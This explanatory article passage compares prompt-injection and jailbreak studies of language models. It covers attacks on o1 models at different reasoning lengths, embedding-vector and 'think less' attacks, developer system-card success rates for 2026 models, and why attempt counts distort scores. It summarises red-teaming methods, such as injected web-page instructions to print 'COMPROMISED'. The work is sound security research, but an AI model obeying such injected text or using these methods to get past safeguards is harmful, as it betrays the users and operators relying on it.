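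Many of the tests used arithmetic, where success is easy to judge. The prompt gave the model a problem such as 74 + 98 and told it to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a language model to write the passage and revise it after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.

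The first attack grew stronger with more examples, but for any fixed number, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings of a test where web pages contained instructions to print "COMPROMISED". In a few arithmetic tests, the success rate rose before it fell. Multiplying the answer by seven, as the attacker wants, takes some reasoning, so a model that barely reasons may fail to do it.

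Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, then tried each prompt on the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Average attempts per success | Success rate per attempt | Prompts from other levels that also worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
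| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 (longest) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

The longest reasoning roughly halved the attack success rate per attempt, which is a modest gain. The three middle reasoning levels hardly differ.

Longer reasoning did not help against every attack:

- When a language model reworded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level. Zaremba and colleagues blame the automatic judge, which counted answers that OpenAI's policies allow. One example asks how people plagiarised in the past, and the answer is fairly general. They conclude that more reasoning doesn't help when the rule itself is ambiguous.
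- An attacker with the model's weights can insert arbitrary embedding vectors instead of real tokens. With enough unrestricted vectors, this attack succeeded almost every time. Users of a commercial service can't do it.
- A "think less" prompt got o1-mini to shorten its reasoning, which made it easier to fool. It worked less well on o1-preview.
- Some answers took far more reasoning than usual for the level. The attacks succeeded more often on these than on typical answers at every level except the lowest, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

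*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also become more robust when they reason for longer, but only if the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, probably because a longer text has more places where something harmful or secret can appear.

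### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish the results of safety tests on new models in system cards. The most detailed recent figures on prompt injection come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within the given number of attempts.

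| Model | Developer | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | – | 20.8% |

According to TechFeed, the test has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, using tools and operating a computer. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had become too hard to fool. All the models took the same test, which makes the comparison more useful than most. But Anthropic helped design the test and its own models were among those compared. A collection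 of existing attacks may also miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker would find.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent. For an earlier model, Opus 4.6, attack success depended heavily on the setting. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by SuperAlign, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding task, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

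Other developers publish less, according to VentureBeat's comparison of their documents. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score, for known attacks on the model's connections to other services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta offered only a benchmark of 97 tasks for its open models.

The evidence on jailbreaks is harder to compare. Anthropic says that Opus 5 behaves similarly to Opus 4.8 in long conversations, and that the safety instructions in its chat product improved the handling of harmful requests. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, an outside testing firm, measured a jailbreak success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of 4.3% at baseline and 78.5% over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures.

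### Why scores from different studies can't be ranked

The number of attempts alone can turn a low success rate into a high one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 14% in 15 attempts and 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, in 100. A developer could therefore report the same model as 99% secure based on single attempts, or as broken 63% of the time based on sets of 100.

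A score for one number of attempts doesn't reliably predict the score for another, because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 on Gray Swan's older benchmark. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The reported rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder than others. For example, if attempts succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average for one attempt is 1%, but 100 attempts succeed at least once in only 43% of scenarios.

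Studies also define an attempt differently. When TextFooler attacks one review, the result counts as a single success or failure, though the attack may have queried the classifier hundreds of times. In a test with a fixed list of attacks, an attempt may be one message written for another model. Nasr and colleagues found that such messages can fail every time against a model that an adaptive search usually fools.

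Scores also depend on how responses are judged. AdvGLUE has a correct label for every example, and the injection tests can check whether the model took a particular action, but lenient judges can inflate jailbreak scores, a problem StrongREJECT was designed to prevent.

*Risk Under Pressure* addresses part of the problem by plotting an attack's success against the computation it uses. The plot shows how quickly a defence weakens as the attack uses more computation, but only for the attack tested.

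Comparisons are safest within a single test. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is good evidence of improvement against those attacks. The larger fall from Opus 4.5's 63% to Opus 5's 2.0% is harder to interpret because the benchmark changed in between and the number of attempts dropped from 100 to 15.
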